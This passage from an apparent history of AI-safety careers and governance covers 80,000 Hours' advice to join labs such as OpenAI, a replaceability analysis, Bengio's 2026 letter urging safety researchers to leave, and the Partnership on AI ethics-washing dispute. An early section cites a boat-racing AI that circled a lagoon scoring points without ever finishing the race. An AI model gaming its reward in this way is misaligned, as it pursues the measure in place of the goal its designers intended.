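While MIRI was withdrawing from the wider field, 80,000 Hours, the best-known source of career advice for people who shared MIRI's worries, was sending them to the labs. The nonprofit is part of the effective altruism movement and advises people on how to do the most good through their work. In July 2017 its research director, Wiblin, interviewed Dario Amodei, a safety researcher at OpenAI whose ties to Holden Karnofsky had been disclosed by Open Philanthropy along with its grant. At the end of *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Wiblin told listeners that 80,000 Hours was coaching people to get jobs at places like OpenAI. He said such a job was one of the most high-impact roles anyone could take, if they were able to do it.

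More advice followed. 80,000 Hours' *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018) was an interview with a safety researcher at DeepMind, and partly a response to Amodei's. Paul Christiano, Amodei's colleague, gave a long interview later that year. In November, *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) described quick routes into safety work for engineers. One of its guests, Daniel Ziegler, had dropped out of a machine learning doctorate at Stanford. He wanted to help shape how AI developed and thought an engineering job at an organisation devoted to aligning AI might be his best option, so he went to OpenAI.

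A recruit could make a visible difference at OpenAI. In July 2017 it had about 55 staff, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks.

### What a job was supposed to give

Amodei's case for the labs came from his view of how safety research works. He distrusted any approach that experiments could not check, because he thought people fool themselves very easily. He wanted to find small versions of the dangers of AGI in existing systems, fix them, and update the fixes as systems improved. One of his examples was a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The AI playing it found a lagoon full of targets and circled there, scoring heavily but never finishing the race. A far more capable system could make the same kind of mistake in a task where the consequences were serious.

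Research like this needs up-to-date systems and a lot of computing power to run them. Amodei said the big labs had more of both than universities, and that this was partly why they were winning the competition for talent. He generally advised people to choose a lab over an academic career, but admitted he was "a bit biased".

Access was much less useful to anyone who agreed with MIRI that the hard problems were theoretical. Amodei accepted that AGI might be so different from current systems that his work would be irrelevant to its safety. This didn't worry him much, since he would then have spent his time on ordinary machine learning. Critics of OpenAI had more reason to worry, because ordinary machine learning at an AGI lab is mostly capabilities research.

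The second benefit was being at a leading lab in the years just before AGI. Amodei said OpenAI's general idea was that people have to be at the forefront of AI to work on its safety, and that whoever is at the forefront is better able to build safety into the final system. He planned to stay in research until AGI arrived, and thought some of the hardest safety problems might be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before then. Wiblin compared this to a student who will write an essay the night before it is due, whenever that is. If the comparison is right, AGI arriving sooner does less harm than critics feared, and it matters a great deal who is working at the leading lab in those last two years. But those people also need the authority to delay a release, which a job on the safety team did not give them.

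Most people at OpenAI thought the risks were worth considering, according to Amodei, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on safety yet. He tried to persuade them with papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the joint paper with DeepMind on learning from human ratings. Some colleagues were convinced. Others replied that the work was just machine learning and that they didn't see what it had to do with AGI, so he planned another paper to explain the connection. OpenAI held safety researchers to the same standard in machine learning as everyone else, which must have made colleagues more willing to listen to them.

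Amodei also hoped for influence between labs. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and thought that friendships between people at the major labs made conflict less likely because friends could talk through their disagreements. In the 2013 race model, such friendships would lower enmity. He wasn't sure this approach would still work once there were many more organisations.

Finally, Amodei said that safety researchers could easily move to other jobs, because their skills were much the same as in the rest of machine learning, which was then so popular that anyone good at it could find work. He gave the example of a colleague who had just left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla. These options made the career a safe choice for the recruit, but it was less obviously good for the world, because other employers wanted the same skills to make AI systems more capable.

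### What it might cost

Nobody who argued for taking lab jobs claimed that doing so would slow AI down. Amodei said he wasn't trying to slow it down, and that if anything his work might speed progress up, though probably only a little. He agreed that more time is always good if safety is the only consideration, but he had no control over the pace of the whole field and preferred to work on things he could change.

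Christiano had thought harder about the danger of competition, which makes his choice of employer more interesting. He said in 2018 that competitive pressure was, in some sense, the only reason there was a problem, since nobody can risk going slowly while others go fast. Without it, he guessed, the problem might be a third as large. He also thought that people's behaviour, such as how much they invested in safety and whether they could reach agreements, affected the outcome more than technical research done in advance. He did the technical research anyway because it was much easier to increase. Adding 10% to it would take very little effort, whereas an equally big change in how people behave would be an epic project. This is a good reason to do alignment research, but a weaker reason to do it at one of the competitors, where the researcher's presence may also affect the competition.

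Employees may also adopt their employer's point of view. Amodei told Wiblin that people had once misunderstood OpenAI as planning to build AGI without safety precautions and give everyone a copy. But Altman had said in 2015 that everyone would get whatever the lab developed, so the idea that everyone would get a copy had some basis. Amodei joined in mid-2016 and was careful to say that he had not been present at the founding, so he was probably repeating in good faith what his colleagues had told him. In 2020, one of OpenAI's supporters praised lunchtime "osmosis" as a way to spread concern about safety, but it could spread employees' good opinion of their lab just as well.

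The lab meanwhile gains a reputation for safety. In its summary of the interview, 80,000 Hours told readers that OpenAI was cooperating closely with DeepMind to ensure that there was "no race to deploy technologies before they're shown to be safe". Amodei himself had made the more modest claim that working together reduced the chance of conflict, and said that extending this to other organisations would not be easy. The cooperation amounted to a handful of safety researchers and one joint paper, but the summary presented it as something close to a guarantee, which would have been very reassuring to a reader choosing an employer.

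The loss of freedom to criticise is harder to document, since the evidence would be things people did not say. In a trivial instance from the same interview, Wiblin asked about OpenAI's budget and Amodei didn't know whether he could give exact numbers. A researcher who said the lab was moving too fast would have risked far more than one who answered a question about its budget.

Organisations outside the labs lost out as well. Bensinger (2016), in *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter*, reported that Leike had left FHI for DeepMind's safety team, and that Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had joined it too. He also mentioned that Ben Hoskin, an investment analyst, had reviewed MIRI and other safety organisations, and that MIRI was halfway to raising $160,000 to cover a shortfall. Donors and job-seekers could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same organisations,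 because a few thousand dollars mattered to MIRI but not to DeepMind, a Google subsidiary that could offer a researcher far more to work with.

Universities were a third option, besides the labs and small nonprofits. Dewey wanted to build up alignment research there by funding professors, workshops and doctoral students, and Open Philanthropy was about to offer its own fellowships. He thought this was among the best ways to prepare even if AGI came soon, because the students already had many of the necessary skills. Academics could also speak freely about OpenAI. But the labs recruited heavily from the same doctoral programmes, so some of the people Open Philanthropy trained were likely to end up at a lab anyway.

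### Would someone else have done it?

Effective altruists usually think about jobs like these in terms of replaceability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab hires a candidate who would do 110 units of work a year over another who would do 100. If the first had not applied, the lab would have hired the second, so the first adds only 10 units. Depending on the job, she is responsible for 10 extra units of capabilities progress or of safety work.

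The likelihood that someone else would take the job reassures people who worry about speeding up a lab, but it reduces the good they can do by just as much. It is inconsistent to say that a capabilities job does no harm because someone else would have done it, but that a safety job does great good. The calculation also has to include what the recruit gives up. If taking the job adds 10 units of safety work, but she would otherwise have done 40 units at a university that nobody else was going to do, the result is a net loss of 30.

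The calculation assumes that the lab would otherwise have filled the post, which was doubtful in this period. Amodei thought that plenty of people in AI cared about safety and that the shortage was of very strong machine-learning researchers. OpenAI would not lower its standard to fill a safety post. If the next candidate fell short of that standard, the post would have stayed empty, and all 110 units count. So the people the labs most wanted were the hardest to replace, whether their work did good or harm.

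It also ignores what happens to the candidate who was turned down. He may well go to another lab and do his 100 units there, perhaps displacing somebody else who then goes to a third. In that case the field gains more than the 10 units the first lab gains. Christiano explained the general principle in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), when asked about selling shares in harmful companies. If an industry loses 1% each of its customers, workers and capital, it will produce roughly 1% less. Each group gets part of the credit for the fall, and how much depends on how strongly the others respond. He was talking about farming animals, and thought every group's part was significant. Applied to AI, this means that an extra researcher adds more than the 10 units of the simple calculation but less than the full 110.

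The calculation is least accurate when the candidates have different goals. For example, the next candidate for a research job might have no interest in safety, while a safety-minded candidate would manage to spend a fifth of her time on it.

| Who gets the job | Safety work | Capabilities work |
|---|---|---|
| The next candidate | 0 | 100 |
| Someone 10% better with the same priorities | 0 | 110 |
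| Someone equally good who spends a fifth of her time on safety | 20 | 80 |
| Someone 10% worse who spends a fifth of her time on safety | 18 | 72 |

The last person in the table is the weakest researcher, but hiring her instead of the next candidate produces 18 more units of safety work and 28 fewer of capabilities work, a much bigger change than a 10% difference in skill makes. This is the best argument for safety-minded people to take jobs whose usual applicants do not think about safety. The argument fails if the employer decides how everyone spends their time, as employers tend to. An engineer hired to train larger models will mostly do that, whatever she thinks about them.

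On a safety team, the other applicants probably care about safety too, so differences in skill matter more. But their priorities could still differ in ways that hours of work don't measure. One applicant might object to a dangerous release that another would accept, and a single objection could matter more than years of research.

### Which job to take

The advice on safety jobs was to apply. 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) listed openings on the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and at MIRI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley and the small organisation Ought. Some of the jobs required no machine learning experience, only a technical degree and the ability to pass a software engineering interview at Google. For the others, the guide told readers to expect at least 200 hours of practice, and to write to the team they hoped to join before they started practising.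 Ziegler had asked Amodei what to study. He and a housemate then spent about six weeks reading 20 to 30 papers and reimplementing some of the main algorithms, before OpenAI hired him for its safety team.

People who could not get a safety job were advised to look for another job that would give them relevant experience, and to move into safety later. The suggestions included one-year programmes at Google, OpenAI, Facebook, Uber and Microsoft. Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain and Ziegler's fellow guest on the podcast, was more encouraging. She thought anyone who could get a job anywhere in Google Brain or DeepMind could probably find the right mentors and start doing relevant work, because some researchers outside the safety teams there also had long-term worries.

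Capabilities jobs were therefore mainly a form of paid training. According to the guide, they were likely to be harder to get than jobs on AGI safety teams. That makes taking one look less harmful, because with many strong applicants the next candidate is nearly as good. But it also makes the plan less likely to work for someone the safety teams have already rejected. And people who join a lab for training may stay for other reasons, such as friends, money and interesting problems.

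The 2018 advice did not discuss whether such a job might make things worse. The guide now ends with a warning that working at a leading lab might cause harm, and a link to a separate article. But 80,000 Hours has kept its conclusion, and years later was still telling critics that a lab could be the best place for some of its readers, even in a role outside safety.

The two kinds of job were also less distinct than the advice made them seem. Amodei believed that the most valuable safety research would also help solve present-day problems, according to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's notes on a talk with him. He said the work on human ratings was good for safety and also let AI systems do more, because people could use it to train them on tasks whose goals were too complicated to write down as a formula. By 2019 Christiano's team, which studied long-term alignment, was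 spending much of its time on preparation such as scaling up language models, because its methods needed systems that could follow human reasoning. Critics of OpenAI thought larger language models were the most dangerous thing it was making. At DeepMind, Pushmeet Kohli thought the line between safety research and other research was blurry, a view Christiano responds to in *Kohli episode discussion in 80k's Christiano interview*.

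The name of the team is therefore a poor guide to a job's effects. A recruit would have learned more by asking whether the lab would pay for the same work if nobody there cared about safety. If it would, the lab could hire someone else to do it, and she is probably helping to speed the lab up. If it wouldn't, the work may not get done without her, but it is also likely to be the first thing the lab cuts when it is short of time.

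Christiano himself left OpenAI in early 2021. In his *AMA* that spring, he said he left largely because he wanted to do more theoretical work and thought OpenAI was not the best place for it. That reason concerns how well OpenAI suited his research, and it is little evidence of whether he had been right to join.

### Bengio asks them to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose work on deep learning helped make the current systems possible, published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026) gave the opposite of the 2017 advice, though it did not condemn people who stay. He agreed that they have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought the companies' safety work was not doing enough to slow a dangerous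 race.

Much of his case was about self-deception, starting with his own. For years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that someone else would find a solution in time. He stopped believing this only when ChatGPT came out. He now suspects the companies' leaders of something similar, since they warn about the risks but keep building the technology. He rejects the argument that America must build AGI before China, and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally.

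Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that it lacks time and "people like you". This gives him an interest in persuading people to leave the labs, but it also means he can offer them somewhere to go.

He was writing a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which had already started the argument. Coxon left on 9 September over fears that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). The most striking response came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He called Coxon correct and said the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger stayed in his job. Other people had resigned from AI labs with similar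 warnings, but this time important staff who were still at the company publicly agreed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

That weakens the old worry that employees cannot speak freely, at least for senior people at Anthropic, but it also makes their position harder to explain. Coxon said that many of his former colleagues had become resigned to the race and felt that the best they could do was to make their own work as safe as possible. There is a respectable argument that if the race will go on regardless, the systems it produces will be somewhat safer if careful people work on them. Altman used the same reasoning in 2015 to argue that someone other than Google should build AGI.

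The argument fits some jobs better than others. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced in November 2025 that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document that sets out how it should behave. The simple replaceability calculation hardly applies to this work, because no outsider can do it and a different person might do it quite differently. Carlsmith showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

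One premise of the 2017 advice no longer held by 2020. Amodei had described OpenAI as a nonprofit funded by donations, but it took investment from Microsoft in 2019, and Bengio now writes that shareholders constrain company leaders. Other premises have changed since 2020. In 2017 Amodei thought it was relatively early in the game, whereas Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's resignation became public, thinks people may be living with AI agents smarter than any human within a couple of years. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

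Persuading colleagues that the danger is real also matters less than it did. In the week before Bengio's letter, Altman and Amodei both spoke to the UN Security Council, and by Bengio's account their speeches were very similar to his own. If the heads of the companies already agree with the safety team and are still racing, a new recruit is unlikely to stop the race by convincing colleagues. Amodei's hope that friendships would keep the labs from racing has not been borne out either, since he now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

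The alternatives to working at a lab have also improved. In 2017 someone who turned down a lab could choose between universities and a few small nonprofits. LawZero now has more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to Bengio, and hopes to raise billions. The companies' budgets are still far larger, so the argument for joining a lab that has changed least, and that Bengio concedes, is that it gives access to computing power and the newest models.

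Whether leaving would help depends partly on how many people go. If one safety researcher resigns, the company hires the next candidate and loses only the difference in what the two can contribute, while her new employer may gain nearly the full value of her work. If a hundred resign together, the company may run out of good replacements and would find it harder to present itself as careful. But its remaining staff would also be less worried about safety, at the time Amodei expected the hardest safety problems to become solvable.

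Benton's next job partly avoids this choice. At METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems, he can study the newest models without working for the companies that sell them. He will see less of what happens inside a company than he did as an employee, and how much he sees will depend largely on what the companies agree to show him.

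## Civil society in the Partnership on AI, and Access Now's resignation

Human rights and civil liberties groups had a similar dispute over the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies set up to discuss the ethics of their own products. These groups worried mostly about surveillance, policing and discrimination, which could happen without AGI. Joining gave them regular contact with the companies, which benefited from being associated with some of the best-known names in human rights.

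Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on 28 September 2016. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, called for "new models of open collaboration and accountability", while DeepMind would not say who sat on its own ethics board. He and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft were the first co-chairs. Horvitz promised a "fiercely independent" organisation, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. The founding companies were paying for it and did not disclose how much.

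### Who ran it, and what it could require

Apple joined in January 2017, and six directors from outside the founding companies took seats on the board. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) lists among them Carol Rose, who ran the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. An AGI lab therefore held one of the seats meant to balance the companies, though OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit at the time.

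In May 2017 the Partnership on AI announced 22 more members, 14 of them nonprofits, including Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and UNICEF. Nick Bostrom's institute, FHI, also joined (Oxford Martin School, *FHI joins leading tech firms in AI safety mission*). The Partnership now included groups worried about AGI as well as groups worried about police cameras. By October 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit or civic groups.

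The bylaws require equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Google and DeepMind share a seat and take turns filling it. The board approves new members and the overall strategy, but directors do not decide what a project concludes. The Partnership says this limit prevents directors from dictating results, even when its recommendations conflict with the founding companies' interest in profit. The same limit meant Rose and the other nonprofit directors could not insist on a recommendation the companies disliked.

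Leibowicz (2025), who worked on the Partnership's projects, explains in *Regulating Reality* that companies make an annual contribution, while nonprofits pay nothing. Foundations such as MacArthur and Ford have also given money.

The Partnership had very little power over its members. Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists its aims as sharing good practice, informing the public, providing a place for discussion and encouraging socially useful AI. The Partnership's guidance is voluntary. Its governance page mentions a yearly payment from companies but no duty to follow a recommendation or to consult a nonprofit before launching a product.

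When the nonprofits joined the Partnership on AI, Roman (2017) wondered in *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* how much influence they would have on questions that could conflict with the companies' business interests.

### Reasons for joining

Rose wrote in a statement for the Partnership on AI that she was pleased to have "a seat at the table" with the people who would shape AI. Open Philanthropy wanted a seat on OpenAI's board for much the same reason, but the ACLU risked less. It already used lawsuits, legislation and public campaigns to get what it wanted, and could keep using them if the conversation achieved nothing.

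ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, had a more specific reason. Since 2014 it had been working inside the bodies that set technical rules for the internet, trying to get human rights written into their founding documents, and it hoped to do the same in AI. The comparison is imperfect, because a device that ignores an internet standard may fail to communicate with other devices, while a company's products would work just as well if it ignored the Partnership's guidance.

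Others mainly wanted to learn and to be heard. HRDAG (2019), a group of data scientists who work on human rights, looked forward to discussing the benefits and harms of AI with companies and academics.

Access Now, an international organisation that defends human rights online, joined the Partnership in about 2019. In its announcement, it wrote that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that binding safeguards were also needed. It thought civil society could make the Partnership's work more grounded and impartial, and it wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", although the Partnership had no means of enforcing anything.

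### Access Now leaves

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020, about a year after joining. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role". It had joined hoping to affect how companies behaved, but did not find that the Partnership had "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. Nonprofits made up most of the membership by then, so if Access Now was right, their numbers had brought them little influence.

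Access Now also objected to what the Partnership published. It wanted human rights impact assessments, red lines that no use of AI could cross, and an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. It wrote that members disagreed too radically for their joint work to be useful for these purposes. Governments were becoming more willing to ban such technology, and Access Now preferred to spend its time persuading them. Its letter thanked the Partnership for "a good learning experience".

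The second complaint was predictable, because an organisation that tried to find common ground among its members was unlikely to call for a ban on facial recognition. Its members included Amazon and Microsoft, which sold the technology, and the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigned against it. The Partnership had published a guide to facial recognition for policymakers, but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

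The first complaint, that companies had not changed, is the more serious. Access Now gave no examples, and a year is a short time in which to judge, but the Partnership's reply did little to refute the complaint. Its executive director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice "takes a lot of time" and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said it was already seeing results in "some of the incremental choices" its corporate members had made, and cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a contest to build software that detects deepfakes, or realistic fake videos. The Partnership oversaw the contest, but the contest was Facebook's own, so Facebook's participation is poor evidence that the Partnership had changed the company's behaviour. Lyons also mentioned work on fairness and transparency, but would not name the companies involved.

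On facial recognition, Lyons said the Partnership decided case by case where it could do the most good and would not always be the right body to take a stance. It could still make sure the debate was well informed and its members talked to each other directly.

Amazon and Microsoft had paused sales of facial recognition to American police that June, during enormous protests over racial injustice. The protests probably influenced the companies more than the Partnership did.

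Outsiders could not easily check whether engagement was working, because the people who said it was could not or would not give details. The same was true of Holden Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI. In 2026 the Partnership on AI announced an annual assessment of progress on responsible AI and a public database, due in spring 2027, that will begin by tracking what follows from international summits.

### The charge of ethics washing

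Access Now did not accuse the Partnership of bad faith. Others had already argued that voluntary ethics work did harm because companies could point to it when legislators considered binding rules, a practice critics called "ethics washing".

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that ethics had become the "easy" option for governments that were unable or unwilling to regulate. He described a conference at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, but she took no responsibility for the company's use of it and blamed the British government instead. DeepMind could apparently consider itself ethical whether or not it had stayed within the law.

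Wagner's main example was the European Commission, which planned to base ethical guidelines for AI on the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The charter was already law, so he asked why the Commission did not just apply it to AI. People can go to court when a company violates their legal rights, but not when it violates ethical guidelines. The Commission had hinted at stricter rules without saying what would trigger them. Wagner concluded that companies would probably have to break the guidelines often, and publicly, before the Commission acted.

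Wagner did not want to abandon ethics, and offered six tests for telling serious efforts from empty ones. They include early and regular participation by outsiders, independent oversight, openness about how decisions are made, and a guarantee that ethics will not replace legal rights. He did not discuss the Partnership, but it would have done well on participation and badly on oversight and openness. Its published rules included no outside check on whether companies followed its guidance, and it rarely revealed which members had contributed to a policy paper.

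Rodrigo Ochigame made the charge against the Partnership itself in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). As a graduate student, Ochigame had worked on AI ethics under Joichi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, which was a member of the Partnership. Ito's resignation over his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein prompted Ochigame to write the article.

Ochigame's argument starts from three ways a government can treat a technology. It can leave companies to follow voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that barely affect profits, or restrict or ban the technology. Companies tend to support the first two and oppose the third. Large companies may even prefer mild rules to none, because they can afford specialists to comply with them and smaller competitors often can't. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft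 lobbied for laws that would instead require steps such as testing it for bias. Talk of "fair" or "ethical" AI favors the milder kind of law, because it implies that the technology is acceptable once it has been fixed.

The best evidence concerns a California bill to abolish cash bail. Under the bill, courts would rely more on algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing someone before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to help write a statement on the bill. Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use these tools at all. The draft statement instead listed minimum requirements for using them responsibly. One colleague wrote in an internal email that the presence of the ACLU, MIT and other nonprofits "practically ends up serving a legitimating function", and that none of them had any power in the Partnership.

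Ito privately agreed with much of this. He told an investor that the Partnership would "water down" what his lab tried to say. Ochigame reports that in January 2019 Ito and Suleyman discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing", though both said they had started with better intentions. Suleyman did not respond to a request for comment. The Media Lab stayed in the Partnership.

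The emails, written during the dispute, show that some members felt used, but they are weaker evidence that companies softened the statement to protect their profits. By Ochigame's account, none of the major companies in the Partnership sold these tools. Ochigame thought this explained why the staff could make a concession in the final version, which reported that many experts believed nobody should be jailed on a score alone without an individual hearing. But it also means the companies had little direct reason to want a weak statement. The staff may just have been looking for words that every member could accept. By 2020 VentureBeat was describing the Partnership as opposed to using algorithms in pretrial risk assessments, which is much closer to what Ochigame's group had wanted.

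### Weaker rules instead of a faster race

Critics of engagement with OpenAI feared that legitimacy would help the lab attract money and staff, which would push its rivals to move faster. Amazon and Google could already attract both without the ACLU's help. Critics of ethics washing worried instead that legislators might decide a law was unnecessary if respected human rights groups were already working with the companies. That could weaken regulation even if no company developed AI any faster. Joining the Partnership, like Open Philanthropy's taking a board seat at OpenAI, implied an endorsement whether or not the new member intended one.

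The two groups therefore had opposite reactions to companies working together. For people who feared a race, meetings between Google, Microsoft and DeepMind were good news because trust between rivals makes it easier for each to be careful, while Ochigame saw the same meetings as a lobby. But the two harms can occur together. Askell and colleagues thought regulation and liability kept competing drug companies careful, so if voluntary ethics delayed such rules for AI, it would also have left less to restrain a race.

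### The case for staying

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, agreed that ethics washing was a problem but argued in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that its critics had made the opposite mistake and come to treat moral philosophy itself as a public relations exercise. People need moral reasoning to judge any policy, including a law. Someone who wants to ban facial recognition, for example, has to explain what freedom or equality requires and why better software would not be enough.

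This is a good defence of ethics, but it does not justify joining the Partnership. In a later version of the essay, published in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, McNealy and colleagues, 2021), Bietti counted the Partnership among the corporate efforts she found too limited and opportunistic. She thought what mattered about an ethics board was whether its decisions could constrain a company's pursuit of profit, which the Partnership's decisions could not do.

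In the same issue, Ben Green wrote that the Partnership's civil society members did not appear to have significant influence. He cited only Access Now's letter for this, so his judgment adds little independent evidence. Green also reported that some readers thought Ochigame had oversimplified by overlooking the many scholars and activists who used ethics to expose what companies were doing.

Leibowicz defends participation more directly. She points out that many of the Partnership's civil society members want to work with industry because doing so advances their work and improves its technical quality. She regards tension over corporate involvement as normal for any organisation that brings companies and their critics together. Her connection to the Partnership gives her a reason to think well of it, but also a closer view of what its members got from it.

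The strongest argument for staying comes from the record of the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Both were members, and both led or supported campaigns that won bans on facial recognition in American cities. Membership evidently did not stop them from demanding the kind of law that Ochigame said the companies most wanted to avoid. Voluntary ethics did not prevent regulation in the EU either, which followed its guidelines with a binding AI Act. Voluntary ethics may still have delayed or weakened some laws, but that is much harder to establish.

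If Access Now's time was better spent campaigning for bans, as it said, it had less reason than the ACLU to stay. Its departure put its criticism in the news, which another year of meetings might not have done. But more than fifty nonprofits remained, so the Partnership could still present itself as a broad coalition. In December 2018 Ochigame had urged the Media Lab to quit, say so publicly and help form a rival alliance. Access Now quit and said so publicly, but it acted alone. If most of the nonprofits had left with it, the companies would have had trouble calling what remained a partnership with civil society, though Rose and her colleagues would also have lost their places in the Partnership.
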